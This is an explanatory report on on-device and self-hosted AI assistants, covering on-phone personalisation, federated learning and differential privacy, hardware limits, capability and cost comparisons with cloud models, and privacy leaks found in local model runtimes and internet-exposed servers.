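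Geyko and colleagues personalized a 3-billion-parameter model in 4-bit form on an iPhone 17 Pro. Training on one person's 405 past product reviews took 1.74 hours and used 47% of a full battery charge. With 987 reviews, the battery died a little over halfway through. The screen also had to stay on with the training app open, because iOS didn't let the app use the graphics processor in the background.

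The team trained an adapter for each of 100 people and had the model predict how they would tag films. Accuracy rose from 36.6% to 48.6%, almost the same as with adapters trained on a server. Adapters trained on somebody else's history raised accuracy by only 1.2 points, so most of the gain came from personal information. The eight users with the longest histories, at least 100 records each, gained 17 points on average, while the rest gained between 0 and 4.

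The personal adapter made a large difference on only one of seven tasks, film tagging. The score fell slightly on paraphrasing tweets in the user's own style, the test closest to writing to a sister. That test had only about one question per user, so it is weak evidence, but there is no sign yet that using half a battery charge would get a user better messages.

Other researchers are trying to make the process less demanding on the phone. *First-Order LoRA Training with Phone NPUs* (Zheng, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) moves the heaviest calculations to the phone's neural processor, a chip that phones already use to run models, and tests this on nightly personalisation. *LoRA-generating hypernetworks for efficient on-device LLM generative personalization* (Augenstein, Ding and colleagues, 2026) skips training on the phone. A developer trains a second network once, and each phone runs that network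 on the user's text to generate an adapter.

Training a personal adapter for each user is still research, and the models on today's phones have the same parameters for everyone. The owner can't read an adapter, but can delete it and train another without the message that caused a problem.

### On-device and self-hosted systems in late 2026

An on-device assistant runs where most of the data already is, but it has to share a phone's memory and battery with everything else. A self-hosted server can hold a larger model and stay on all day, but the user has to set it up, copy data to it and keep it secure.

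Siri AI, the best-known assistant with a large on-device part, splits its work between the device and data centres. Stan (2026), in *Apple rebuilds Siri on Google AI and Nvidia chips at WWDC*, reports that it uses a custom version of Google's Gemini running on Nvidia data-centre chips. Apple's software head, Craig Federighi, said the company never stores the data.

OpenClaw, an open-source agent, is a prominent self-hosted example. The user installs it on a computer at home or on a rented server and connects it to files and apps. The usual reason, according to TechRadar's *How to self-host your own AI agent*, is that files and prompts given to services such as Copilot pass through servers the user doesn't control. But a self-hosted agent may still use a model hosted elsewhere. Saad-Falcon and colleagues found that OpenClaw and a similar program, Hermes Agent, send nearly every query to a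 cloud model, often with sensitive data from the user's machine.

OpenClaw can also use a local model, and this has become easier. Its Windows installer now suggests models with about 30 billion parameters on PCs that have a suitable Nvidia graphics card and at least 24 gigabytes of memory, according to ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Improves User Onboarding* (2026), a machine-written summary of the project's own announcement. This is consistent with the estimate of 17 gigabytes for a model of this size. Ahmed (2026) warns in *Setting up OpenClaw isn’t as straightforward as the internet wants you to* that setup on weaker machines is harder than online guides suggest.

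| System | Where the memory is | Where the model runs | What running the model sends out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Siri AI | The user's device | On the device or on protected servers | Personal text that a harder request needs |
| OpenClaw with a cloud model | The user's computer or server | The provider's servers | Everything in each prompt |
| OpenClaw with a local model | The user's computer or server | The same machine, or another the user controls | Nothing |

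Only the last of these is a local assistant. OpenClaw's users also have to look after their own records. The notes for its October release, *v2026.10.1* (2026), list full backups among the new features. These protect against a broken disk, but they can also preserve a note that the user later deletes.

Small models work badly with instructions that developers wrote for large ones. Saad-Falcon and colleagues address this by using a powerful cloud model, but only in advance. The cloud model analyzes logs of the local assistant's failures and suggests changes to the assistant's prompts, tools and settings. The software keeps a change only if it helps on separate test questions, and afterwards the assistant runs without the cloud. The method protects privacy only if the logs come from practice tasks, because logs of the user's own requests would expose the information the user wanted to keep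 local.

### Sharing improvements without sharing the text

Some learning needs data from many people. Before training any personal adapter, Geyko and colleagues trained a shared one on other users' records to teach the model the task. No single phone has that data, but federated learning can train a shared model while the data stays on people's devices.

Google has used it for years in its phone keyboard, Gboard, which suggests the next word as people type. The server sends the current model to a few thousand phones. Each phone trains it for a short time on what its owner has typed and sends back only the change in the parameters, Δ. The server averages the changes from *m* phones and adds the result to the old parameters θ:

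θ(new) = θ(old) + (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δₘ)/*m*

Federated learning trains a shared model over hundreds or thousands of rounds. *Private Federated Learning in Gboard* (Zhang, Ramage and colleagues, 2023) describes the benefit as keeping raw data, such as typed text, on each user's device.

But researchers have reconstructed training data from updates alone, so Google added differential privacy. Each phone shrinks its update if it is longer than a fixed limit *C*, so nobody can have a large influence on the result. The server then adds random noise. In *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), the noise had a standard deviation of 7*C*, seven times the largest contribution a single phone could make. With 6,500 phones in each round, the noise hides any one phone's contribution but mostly preserves the pattern they share.

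Differential privacy states the protection as an inequality. Let *D* and *D*′ be two sets of data that differ only in what one person, or in Gboard's case one device, contributed. A training method *M* is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every set *S* of possible results,

Pr[*M*(*D*) in *S*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[*M*(*D*′) in *S*] + δ

When ε is small, training would be almost as likely to produce the same model without any one person's data. The number δ is a tiny allowance for cases where the limit set by ε fails. For seven Gboard models that rank candidate words, Xu and colleagues report ε between 5.1 and 9.6, with δ at one in ten billion.

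This guarantee covers everything a device contributed during training, and it holds against anyone who later examines the model. It has several gaps:

- Somebody who types on both a phone and a tablet gets weaker protection, because the unit is the device.
- Google adds the noise on its own servers, so users have to trust it to do so.
- Only two of the models also used secure aggregation, a cryptographic method that shows the server the sum of the updates but not any single one.
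- The reported figures leave out the privacy cost of a modest amount of preliminary tuning.

The values of ε are also high. At ε = 9.6, the inequality allows one person's data to make a result more than 14,000 times as likely. Real attacks usually achieve much less than this worst case, but the formal guarantee is weak.

*Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao et al., 2026) describes a new version of the system, in which phones encrypt the training data itself and upload it. Only programs that Google has published can decrypt the data, inside hardware built for confidential computing, and outsiders can read those programs to check that they add the noise. In a live test with 3.5 million devices in each group, people typed as fast with an English model trained this way as with the one in use, and the new model's privacy loss was about a third as large.

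The team measured that cost with a related quantity, ρ, which fell from 0.641 to 0.215. A standard formula converts it:

ε = ρ + 2√(ρ ln(1/δ))

The new model has an ε of at most 4.7 instead of 8.3, with the same δ. The privacy guarantee is stronger and easier to check, but typed text now leaves the phone, and users rely on encryption and hardware to protect it. Daly and colleagues still call this federated learning because they define the term by the control people have over their data rather than by where the computing happens.

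The largest model trained with the new system has 10 million parameters, and a small assistant model has about 300 times as many. So Gboard is good evidence that a company can improve word suggestions this way, but nobody has shown that the method would work for the model behind an assistant.

### Why the personal part has to stay hidden from the provider

Differential privacy keeps a shared model from learning much about any one person. This suits a keyboard company's shared model, but it is a problem for a provider that wants to personalize its service while learning little about each user. The simplest example is a preference with two options.

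Suppose a user prefers either quiet restaurants or lively ones, and the provider considers both equally likely. The phone sends a report that is ε-differentially private (with δ = 0). By definition, any given report can be at most e^ε times as likely from a user who likes quiet places as from one who likes lively places, and the other way round. Say that a report *r* points towards "quiet". By Bayes' rule, since the two options started out equal,

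P(quiet | *r*) = P(*r* | quiet) / (P(*r* | quiet) + P(*r* | lively)) ≤ e^ε / (1 + e^ε)

At ε = 1 this is 2.718/3.718, or 73%. At ε = 0.1 it is 52.5%, barely better than tossing a coin.

| ε | Best possible chance of guessing the preference |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52.5% |
| 0.5 | 62.2% |
| 1 | 73.1% |
| 2 | 88.1% |
| 4 | 98.2% |

A phone can reach this limit exactly with randomised response, which the statistician Stanley Warner proposed in 1965 for surveys on sensitive subjects. The phone reports the true preference with probability e^ε/(1 + e^ε) and the opposite otherwise. *Discrete Distribution Estimation under Local Privacy* (2016) cites a proof that any other private report about a two-way choice is equivalent to randomised response with extra noise, so no other report can do better.

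The same limit applies when the provider uses the report to help the user. If it picks a restaurant from the report alone at ε = 1, it will choose the wrong kind at least 27% of the time. Accuracy falls further when the same total ε has to cover more preferences, because the privacy losses add up. A user who wants a total ε of 1 across ten independent preferences can use an ε of 0.1 for each, and the provider will get about 5.25 of them right on average, compared with 5 by guessing.

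People with unusual tastes lose the most. Suppose the provider already knows that 90% of people prefer quiet restaurants. At ε = 1, a report of "lively" raises the chance that this user really is in the minority from 10% to only 23%, so the best guess is still "quiet". *Auditing Privacy Mechanisms via Label Inference Attacks* (2024) proves more generally that when one option is likely enough beforehand, the best guess is the same whatever the user reports. Everyone who likes lively places would then get a quiet one, whatever they report.

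The proof covers only what the provider learns from the report. A provider that also holds the user's past bookings could guess much better from those. The personal calculation has to run somewhere the provider can't see, but the proof doesn't require that to be the user's own hardware. Confidential computing is an attempt to build such a place in a data centre.

### Joint differential privacy and the billboard

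*Mechanism Design in Large Games* (Kearns, Pai and colleagues, 2012) addresses the same problem in game theory, for services that advise many people at once, such as by suggesting routes to drivers. Each driver's route has to depend on their destination, so ordinary differential privacy would make the advice useless. But the service need not reveal much about that driver to anyone else.

Their solution, joint differential privacy, leaves each person's own result out of the guarantee. Let *D* and *D*′ again differ only in person *i*'s data, and let *M*(*D*)₋ᵢ stand for the results that everybody except *i* receives. The requirement, for every *i*, is

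Pr[*M*(*D*)₋ᵢ in *S*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[*M*(*D*′)₋ᵢ in *S*] + δ

Under joint differential privacy, a route-planning service can fully personalize its advice to each driver, and the other drivers would learn little about where that driver was going even if they pooled their routes. Joint differential privacy alone doesn't protect users from the provider, though, because the service may still read every destination.

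The billboard construction goes further by dividing the work between the service and its users. In *Private Matchings and Allocations* (Hsu, Huang and colleagues, 2013), a service publicly posts one differentially private message, and each person combines it with their own data to work out their own result. The paper uses this to allocate goods among buyers. Each good has a posted price that rises with a noisy count of the bids for it. Nobody pays these prices, which only steer people away from goods in high demand.

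The same method could spread diners across a city. Say the user's phone rates a canalside restaurant at 0.9 and a bistro at 0.7, and their posted prices are 0.4 and 0.1. The phone subtracts each price from its rating, gets 0.5 for the canalside restaurant and 0.6 for the bistro, and picks the bistro without having to post the ratings on the billboard.

*Truthful Linear Regression* (2015) gives a form of the billboard lemma in which the whole arrangement is ε-jointly differentially private if the posted message is ε-differentially private. This is because everyone else's results depend on a given user's data only through the posted message, and nothing they do with that message can make it reveal more about that user.

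In Hsu and colleagues' design, people send their bids to a service they trust. *Online Allocation with Differential Privacy* (2026) uses the lemma to show that the result still satisfies joint differential privacy if each user's device adds enough noise before sending anything. Users then don't have to trust the service, but the message on the billboard is less accurate.

Hsu and colleagues also prove that sharing out goods this way works well only when there are enough copies of each good. One more guest can go unnoticed in a restaurant with many free tables, but if there is only one table, everyone else can tell when somebody has taken it.

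A local assistant has the same structure, with the open-weight model as the billboard. Everyone downloads the same model, and each user's phone or home server combines it with the index, the memory file and any adapter. A user who sends nothing back reveals none of their preferences to the model's developer, which corresponds to ε = 0. The assistant can then follow those preferences as closely as its abilities allow, including unusual ones that a provider working from noisy reports would have to ignore. Kearns and colleagues also require people to keep their own results to themselves, but an assistant that books a table has to tell the restaurant.

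## What does a user give up with an on-device or self-hosted assistant?

A local assistant's model has to fit on hardware that the user owns or rents, which limits the model's capability and therefore how well the assistant can follow the user's preferences. The case for local assistants is that the gains in privacy and in willingness to share outweigh this loss. Nobody has yet shown that people share more with a local assistant, so the gain in privacy alone may have to justify the loss.

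### How memory limits a model's size and speed

Storing a model takes

memory in bytes = number of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

A model with 8 billion parameters at 4 bits each needs 4 GB of memory, plus a little for the scales and offsets. An iPhone 17 Pro can just about hold that, because iOS lets one app use around 6 of the phone's 12 GB. The Gemini model that Apple has licensed reportedly has 1.2 trillion parameters. At 4 bits each, they would take 600 GB, the entire memory of 50 such phones.

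Memory also limits speed. A model writes one token at a time, and for each token the processor has to fetch parameters from memory. If it needs all of them, then

tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ model size

where bandwidth is the amount of data the memory can deliver each second. A phone that delivers 60 GB a second can run the 4 GB model at no more than 15 tokens, or about 11 words, a second. That is faster than most people read, but a 16 GB model on the same memory would manage fewer than four tokens.

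Real speeds are lower than memory bandwidth alone would allow. In *LM-METER*, Wang, Chai and colleagues (2025) ran three generations of Alibaba's smallest Qwen models on a Google Pixel 8 Pro. Each model has half a billion parameters and takes up about 1 GB at its original 16-bit precision, so memory at 60 GB a second would allow about 60 tokens a second. The phone produced between 17 and 23 tokens a second. The newest model was the most accurate and the slowest.

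Many recent models partly avoid this limit with a design called mixture of experts. Each layer holds many alternative sets of parameters, called experts, and a small component picks a few of them for each token. The processor reads only the parameters in use, called active parameters. All the experts still have to stay in memory, because the next token may need different ones.

The table applies both formulas to four models at 4 bits, using a memory bandwidth of 60 GB a second for the phone and 546 GB a second for Apple's M4 Max, a chip for expensive Macs. The M4 Max figure comes from *Intelligence per Watt* (Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues, 2025). The calculated speeds are upper limits, and they ignore whether the model would fit in memory.

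| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Memory | Tokens/s at 60 GB/s | Tokens/s at 546 GB/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 8 billion | 8 billion | 4 GB | 15 | 137 |
| Qwen3-32B | 32 billion | 32 billion | 16 GB | 4 | 34 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 30 billion | 3 billion | 15 GB | 40 | 364 |
| Amazon Ergo | 1.1 trillion | 55 billion | 550 GB | 2 | 20 |

Qwen3-30B-A3B needs almost as much memory as Qwen3-32B but could run about ten times as fast. Mixture of experts therefore helps most on a computer with plenty of fairly slow memory, such as a Mac with 128 GB. It helps little on a phone, where the amount of memory is the first limit.

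The text that a model reads takes up memory too. While it writes, the model keeps a key-value cache, a set of numbers for each earlier token, so that it does not have to reprocess them. For Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model with 32 layers, the cache takes about 131 kilobytes per token. Suppose each of the 950 records in one of LUNAR's twelve-week logs takes 50 tokens. The cache for the whole log would need about 6 GB, more than the model itself, and reading it along with the parameters would slow the phone from 15 tokens a second to about 6. A phone therefore has to search the log instead of loading all of it.

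Phones also run hot and slow their processors to cool off. At the rate that Geyko and colleagues' training drained an iPhone's battery, a full charge would last less than four hours.

Small models can make up for some of their weakness by reasoning, which means writing out intermediate steps before they answer. *HARISSA* (Alkiek, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested this on medical exam questions with a Qwen model of 4 billion parameters. Answering directly, the model got 78.8% right and took 9.8 seconds per question. With reasoning, it got 86.2% right but took 81 seconds, even on a data-centre graphics card with more than ten times a phone's memory bandwidth. The researchers then trained the model to predict from its own internal state whether a direct answer would be wrong, and to reason only in those cases. This kept nearly all of the improvement (85.7%) and cut the average time to 33 seconds,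 which would still be a long wait for a simple request on a phone.

### The gap in general ability

The best open-weight models are about three months behind the best cloud models. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares them on a common scale from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. On December 3, 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368. The top open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 337, a level a proprietary model had first reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, scored 323, a level first reached 177 days earlier.

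Hardly anyone could run these models at home. At 4 bits per parameter, Ergo would almost fill four Nvidia H200 data-centre cards, which have 141 GB of memory each, leaving little room for the cache. Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, has 2.8 trillion parameters and would need 1,400 GB. The three-month gap applies to someone who rents a powerful server.

The size of the gap depends on the test. The research group Epoch AI found an average lag of four months between January and May 2026, or 8 points on its own index, which is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The lag was longer on some skills. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists six to seven months for cybersecurity and about seven months for working out how to assemble furniture from photos.

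*How far behind are open models?*, a LessWrong post, used 17 benchmarks and found that open models trailed closed ones by four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can tune models to public questions, some of which also end up in training data. A user's own requests are more like a private test, so the longer estimate is probably the better guide to everyday use.

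Models that run on a good personal computer are further behind. Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that one gaming graphics card, costing under $2,500, could run models that matched the frontier of 6 to 12 months earlier. For example, a 32-billion-parameter model that LG released in July 2025 scored 74% on a test of graduate-level science questions, close to the 75% that OpenAI's o1 had scored seven months before. Epoch AI warned that developers are more likely to tune small models to benchmarks, so the real lag may be longer. In their May 2026 work on OpenJarvis, Saad-Falcon and colleagues gave the same range for the kinds of task a personal assistant does.

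For phones, the best evidence of what a user gives up is the share of ordinary questions that small models answer well. The Stanford study *Intelligence per Watt* tested more than 20 open-weight models on about a million questions. Half were real messages to ChatGPT, and nearly all the rest were reasoning problems with known answers. For the chat messages, a judge model counted a local answer as a success if it was at least as good as the answer from Qwen3-235B, a much larger open-weight model. A model with 4 billion parameters succeeded on 49.6% of the questions, one with 8 billion on 57.5%, and one with 14 billion on 60.0%. The best was OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, a mixture-of-experts model that fits on a Mac with 128 GB of memory, at 71.3%.

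The study's headline figure is much higher, at 88.7%. It counts a question as answered if any of the 20 or more models got it right, which a user could achieve only by knowing in advance which model to ask. The figure would be high even if the models knew very little. On a test with ten options per question, 20 programs that guessed at random would between them get

1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 88%

of the questions right. Most of the study's questions were open-ended, so guessing doesn't explain the result, but 71.3% is the figure that applies to somebody with one model. For that person, about six of every 20 questions would go to a model that falls short. All the questions were single messages with no personal data attached, and the models date from 2025 or earlier.

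The share that one local model could handle rose from 23.2% in 2023 to 48.7% in 2024, with each year's best model and consumer hardware. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, describes similar progress among large open-weight models. On a combined score where the best model of the period gets 100, Meta's Llama 2 scored 39.9 against 75.7 for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. In December 2024, DeepSeek V3 scored 94.1 against 95.5 for GPT-4o.

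Local models have stayed about as many months behind cloud models since late 2025, but they keep getting more capable. If booking a dinner takes a fixed level of skill, local models will reach that level and remain good enough however much cloud models improve. The lag will still matter for work where people always want the best available help.

### Errands and long tasks

Small models fall further behind larger ones on tasks with many steps than on single questions. Suppose a task takes 20 steps and any mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time finishes 82% of such tasks, while one that is right 95% of the time finishes 36%. Real agents can notice and fix some mistakes, but a weaker model is also worse at noticing them.

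When Saad-Falcon and colleagues replaced Claude Opus 4.6 with the 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5-9B in OpenClaw and Hermes Agent, accuracy fell by 25 to 39 percentage points on two tests of assistant tasks. Rewriting only the prompts to suit the small model recovered about 5 points, and having a cloud model tune the whole system in advance recovered 13 to 32. The tuned local systems came within 3.2 points of the best cloud model on average across eight benchmarks, and matched or beat it on four.

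That is an impressive result for anyone with a good computer, but an ordinary user would find it hard to repeat because the tuning relies on scored test questions, which nobody has for their own inbox. Cloud models have also improved a good deal since Opus 4.6.

The largest open-weight models do better on long tasks. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) uses measurements from METR, a nonprofit that estimates how long a task an AI system can complete. METR expresses this as a time horizon: the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, at which a model succeeds half the time. Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours. Mozilla estimates that open-weight models reach a given horizon about 4.4 months after closed ones. Horizons for closed models double every 5.5 months, so at any moment theirs are

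2^(4.4/5.5) ≈ 1.74

times as long. Mozilla concludes that for tasks under eight hours either kind will do the job. That is generous, because a model at its horizon still fails half the time.

Mozilla also finds that horizons for open-weight models double faster, every 3.9 months. If both rates held, open-weight models would catch up in about 11 months. But Mozilla has long campaigned for open software, and Epoch AI's estimates don't show the gap closing. They put the average gap at three months in October 2025 and four in May 2026.

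### Using personal data

Small models make poor use of the extra personal data that is supposed to make up for a local assistant's weaker model. In the LUNAR tests, the twelve-week log raised Gemini Flash's score by 1.65 points. Without someone picking out the relevant records, Qwen3-8B, which is about as large as a phone can hold, gained at most 0.45 points using search, or 27% as much. In the earlier invented example, the concerned user was better off with a local assistant only if it gave at least 35% of the cloud's benefit. LUNAR doesn't measure benefit in that sense, so the comparison only suggests that a phone-sized model may fall short even for someone who worries about the cloud. With a perfect search, Qwen3-8B would gain 56% as much as Gemini Flash.

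The gap is smaller on a good computer, which can fit Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model of about 18 GB that did well in LUNAR. It almost disappears on a rented server, where a user can run Kimi-K2.6, which scored nearly as high as Gemini Flash. In ordinary conversation, people gained little from memory even with the best cloud models, so they may not lose much with a small model that uses less personal data.

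Errands benefit most from a long and varied record of the user, but they are also the tasks on which small models fall furthest behind larger ones. A phone-based assistant may therefore have complete access to its user's messages and calendar and still book something for the wrong evening.

### What it costs a light user and a heavy user

A hypothetical light user makes 20 requests a day and gets 400 tokens back each time, or about 240,000 tokens a month. A hypothetical heavy user has an agent that generates a million tokens a day, or 30 million a month.

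Both can pay for a frontier model by the token, at $50 per million output tokens in September 2026 according to Alkiek and colleagues. They can also pay a hosting company to run a small open-weight model, at an assumed 50 cents per million. Or they can buy the $2,500 graphics card, use it for four years and leave the computer on all day. The card is assumed to write 60 tokens a second, and the computer to draw 600 watts when busy and 60 when idle, with electricity at 17 cents per kilowatt-hour.

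| Monthly cost | Light user | Heavy user |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier model, paid by the token | $12 | $1,500 |
| Small open-weight model at a hosting company | $0.12 | $15 |
| Small open-weight model on the user's own card | $60 | $72 |

The table doesn't count the text that the models read, which can add a lot to the bill when an agent rereads long files. Many people also pay a flat monthly fee instead of paying by the token.

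The light user's card would be busy for just over two minutes a day. Of the $60, about $52 pays for the hardware, and nearly all the rest pays for electricity the computer uses while idle. If the user already owns a suitable computer for games or work, or is content with the model that fits on their phone, the assistant costs almost nothing extra.

The heavy user saves more than $1,400 a month compared with using the frontier model, but gets a weaker model. A fairer comparison is with the same small model at a hosting company, which costs about a fifth as much as running it at home. The company's cards are busy all day and serve many people at once. When 64 people are waiting for a token, the processor can fetch the parameters from memory once and use them for all 64. Saad-Falcon and colleagues found in 2025 that such batches delivered 11 to 20 times as much accuracy per unit of energy as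 answering one request at a time. A home server usually serves only one person. The roughly 800-fold saving in the group's later work on OpenJarvis counts only the fees for cloud models, leaving out hardware and electricity.

Enthusiasts disagree about the costs. *Open AI in the Wild* (Lee, Howison and colleagues, 2026) examines r/LocalLLaMA, a large Reddit forum for people who run models on their own machines. One member calculated that processing 8 billion tokens at home had cost $20 in electricity, while the cheapest online service would have charged $400. Another calculated that an Apple computer would have to run at full capacity for six years to pay for itself compared with using OpenAI's models. Both could be right, since the first figure leaves out the price of the machine and comes from a large job that kept it busy.

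Falling token prices make buying hardware a worse investment. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that the price of a given level of AI performance is falling faster than for any other transformative technology. Epoch AI put the fall at about 13-fold a year. At that rate, $50 worth of tokens would cost less than $4 a year later. Hardware owners also benefit from some of this progress, because they can download a better model every few months and run it on the card they already have.

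Running the largest open-weight models privately costs far more. At an estimated rental price of $2.50 an hour, one H200 card running continuously costs $1,800 a month, and the five cards Ergo would need cost $9,000. Few people would pay that much to keep everyday preferences private from a company.

### Syncing, updates and downtime

A cloud assistant has the same information on every device, so if the user mentions a gluten allergy on the phone, the assistant can use it on the laptop too. On-device assistants each have their own memory file and index, so software has to copy changes between them and merge the versions when the user edits one while the other is offline. A self-hosted server avoids this by keeping a single copy, but the user's devices have to be able to reach it. If the server's home connection fails 1% of the time, the user can't reach the assistant from outside the home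 for more than three and a half days a year.

An on-device assistant works without a connection, on a plane for example, but it is worse at tasks that involve waiting. A restaurant may take hours to reply to a booking request, and phones restrict what apps can do in the background to save battery. A server at home or in a data centre can keep checking for the reply all night.

Providers update their models without any work by the user. The owner of a self-hosted assistant has to find out that a better model exists, download many gigabytes and check that the prompts and tools still work. A personal adapter works only with the model it was trained for, so it has to be retrained for the new one. Lee and colleagues found that new versions of the programs that run local models often broke existing files. Members of r/LocalLLaMA responded by backing a standard file format, and one of them started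 a more stable version of a popular program.

The same members also complained about updates they had not chosen. One had built a workflow on a company's model, and an unannounced change broke it. Another got very different answers to the same question from the same service. A model on the user's own disk stays the same until the user replaces it, which matters to someone who has spent months getting an assistant to behave as they like.

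### Branwen's objection

Branwen's *Guardian Angels* lists local models among the false goals that designers should avoid, and calls them a particularly dangerous temptation, even though Branwen wants much the same things as people who favour local assistants. The essay rules out any assistant that steers its user for somebody else's benefit. It also rejects ordinary cloud services because of the third-party doctrine, an American legal rule under which people lose most constitutional protection for information they give to a company.

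Branwen complains that most people who argue for local models start out liking them, look for reasons afterwards, and treat the user's time as worthless. The essay quotes Moxie Marlinspike, the founder of the encrypted messaging app Signal: "People don't want to run their own servers, and never will."

It also argues that a house is a poor place for a server. Houses have a limited electricity supply and slow internet connections that often fail. Thieves and relatives can get at the machine, and fires and floods can destroy it. Branwen would put each user's assistant on a dedicated, tamper-proof server in a data centre. The user would reach it over an encrypted connection and check that the server was running the right software. This is a form of confidential computing.

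The assistant Branwen has in mind is also too large to run at home. It would keep training on its user's data as it worked, which Branwen estimates would more than triple the cost of running the model. Branwen tells designers to aim for a system that costs over $1,000 a month. It would work around the clock, so its hardware would never sit idle, and its first customers would be people whose time is worth a great deal, such as chief executives.

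The time spent on maintenance is a strong argument against self-hosting. If a home server takes two hours of work a month and the user values their time at $30 an hour, that work costs another $60 a month, as much as the card and electricity together. The work would cost a chief executive far more.

The objection is much weaker against on-device assistants, because the user doesn't have to run a server. People who would never set up a mail server readily install apps, and Siri AI builds its index on the phone without the owner having to maintain anything. Signal itself keeps its users' message history on their phones. A member of r/LocalLLaMA compared installing a local model with installing Firefox and asked, "Why is it any harder to do it with LLM?" It has been harder because the software was immature, which developers can fix. They can't so easily fix the limits of a phone's memory, so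 Branwen's argument about computing power still applies.

Branwen's comparison also assumes an assistant meant to make its user a hundred times more productive. Someone who wants help with dinner bookings and old messages would compare a local assistant with a cheap subscription, and would care less about having the most capable model. Branwen's startup also has a commercial interest in the answer.

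### Who runs local models, and why

Lee and colleagues provide the best evidence on whether Marlinspike's rule holds for AI. They collected the posts on r/LocalLLaMA from March 2023 to January 2025, sorted them by topic with software, and closely read 134 posts and 2,270 comments.

Some members ran their own models for privacy, including one who used a model in therapy work and had to protect patients. Others wanted a model that worked offline or a service that would not change or fail without warning. Many liked experimenting without running up a bill. Members also resented the limits that companies put on their models, and some used models without those limits to write horror stories or for erotic role-play.

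People were put off mostly by the problems Branwen would predict. Members described a steep learning curve, with instructions and software scattered across many sites, and one called installing a model a "usability nightmare". They also found open-weight models weaker in general, particularly in languages other than English, and thought companies could handle very long inputs more cheaply.

These people spend their free time on a forum about local models, so if they find the software hard to use, most people would find it harder. About 61,000 people commented on the forum in almost two years, or one for every 13,000 of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users. Ollama's download figures suggest that many more people run local models without commenting, although one person or automated system can download it many times. In Zufferey and colleagues' survey, people who ran local models named availability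 as a reason more often than privacy.

The study's posts end in January 2025, and some of the complaints are now out of date. For example, OpenClaw's Windows installer picks a suitable local model automatically, but only on computers with a powerful Nvidia card, which most people don't own. Almost everybody has a phone, and a phone maker can install an assistant that needs no upkeep. So the local assistant most people would accept is an on-device one, which for now has the weakest model.

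## What does local processing fail to protect?

A local assistant is somewhat less capable, but no provider gets the user's record. The information could still reach other programs on the same computer, strangers who get into a home server over the internet, someone who seizes the phone, or the restaurants, colleagues and relatives the assistant writes to. Running the model locally does not protect against most of these, and a self-hosted server adds some risks of its own.

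### Prompts left in memory and logs

In *The Illusion of Local Privacy*, Ibrahim, Ikram and Salama (2026) tested llama.cpp, LM Studio and Ollama, three programs that people use to run models on their own machines. They put a random code into each prompt, then searched the computer for it.

Ollama and LM Studio kept prompts on the device in 205 monitored sessions, as local processing is meant to, and Ollama made no outside connections at all. The team also fed llama.cpp's model-loading code more than 12 million damaged or malicious inputs in 24 hours without making it crash.

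After llama.cpp had answered a prompt, its working memory still contained 13 or 14 readable copies of it. The software copies the text several times while preparing it for the model, then marks that memory as free without erasing it. When 12 people used the same server one after another, researchers could still recover text from 11 of them. A patch that wiped some of the copies removed 69% of the leftover text and slowed answers by less than 0.6%, but left the same number of people exposed. After the program was closed, the researchers found no more text in the memory it had used, but an assistant that waits all night for a restaurant's reply has to keep its program running.

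An intruder needs a program running under the user's own account, such as a malicious plugin, to read these leftovers. Such a program can usually open the user's files too, including a plain-text memory file, so the leftovers often add little risk. They matter more to someone who has deleted a chat or encrypted the record and believes others can't read it.

By default, the version of LM Studio tested also saved prompts to a plain-text log on disk, where the team could read them days later. Turning off one setting stopped this. Ollama left no prompts in the files the team searched. A user who deletes a note from the memory file, the index and the backups could still have a copy in a log they don't know about.

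Families and flatmates who share one server may also be able to load each other's conversations. llama.cpp has an optional feature that saves a conversation so that its owner can resume it. The server checked that each person had a valid key but not that the saved conversation belonged to them. One user could load another's conversation in all 200 attempts. The models then repeated the other person's secret in 126 of those attempts, ranging from all 50 with two of the models to only one with another.

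Response times can also leak information. The server reuses its calculations when a new prompt begins with the same text as an earlier one, so it starts answering sooner. Qwen3.5-9B, for example, started after 47 milliseconds instead of 1,150. A flatmate can therefore check a guess about how somebody's prompt began by timing the response, even over the internet. The guess has to match the text exactly, so this is a much smaller danger than the saved conversations.

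### Servers open to the internet

People who want to reach their home server from a phone sometimes open it to the whole internet. Several groups have counted such servers.

| Count by | Program | Servers found |
|---|---|---|
| SentinelLABS and Censys, over 293 days | Ollama | 175,108 |
| Cyera, May 2026 | Ollama | about 300,000 |
| Ibrahim and colleagues, July 4, 2026 | Ollama | 32,723 |
| Ibrahim and colleagues, July 4, 2026 | llama.cpp | 1,221 |
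| UpGuard, 2025 | llama.cpp | about 400 |

SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers* counts 175,108 servers, but this total includes every server that appeared at any point, and more than a third appeared only once. About 23,000 produced most of the activity, which is consistent with the July count of 32,723. Cyera's *Bleeding Llama* (2026) gives a much higher estimate without explaining it, and Cyera sells data security products. The number of servers at any one time is probably in the tens of thousands.

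SentinelLABS and Cyera disagree about why the servers are open. SentinelLABS says that Ollama accepts connections only from its own machine until someone changes a setting, while Cyera says it listens to the whole network by default. They may be describing different ways of installing it. Anyone running Ollama should check whether their server is open to the network.

A stranger who finds an open server can use it for free, and the owner pays for the electricity. The danger to privacy depends on what the owner has connected to the server. Nearly half of the servers in the SentinelLABS scan reported that they could call tools, which lets the model operate other software. SentinelLABS warns that a stranger wouldn't need to break into such a system, because they could ask it to summarise a private document. The figure probably overstates this danger, since a model can support tools without anyone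 having connected any. But if an open server is connected to its owner's inbox, a stranger could ask it about the owner's sister and get the same answers the owner would.

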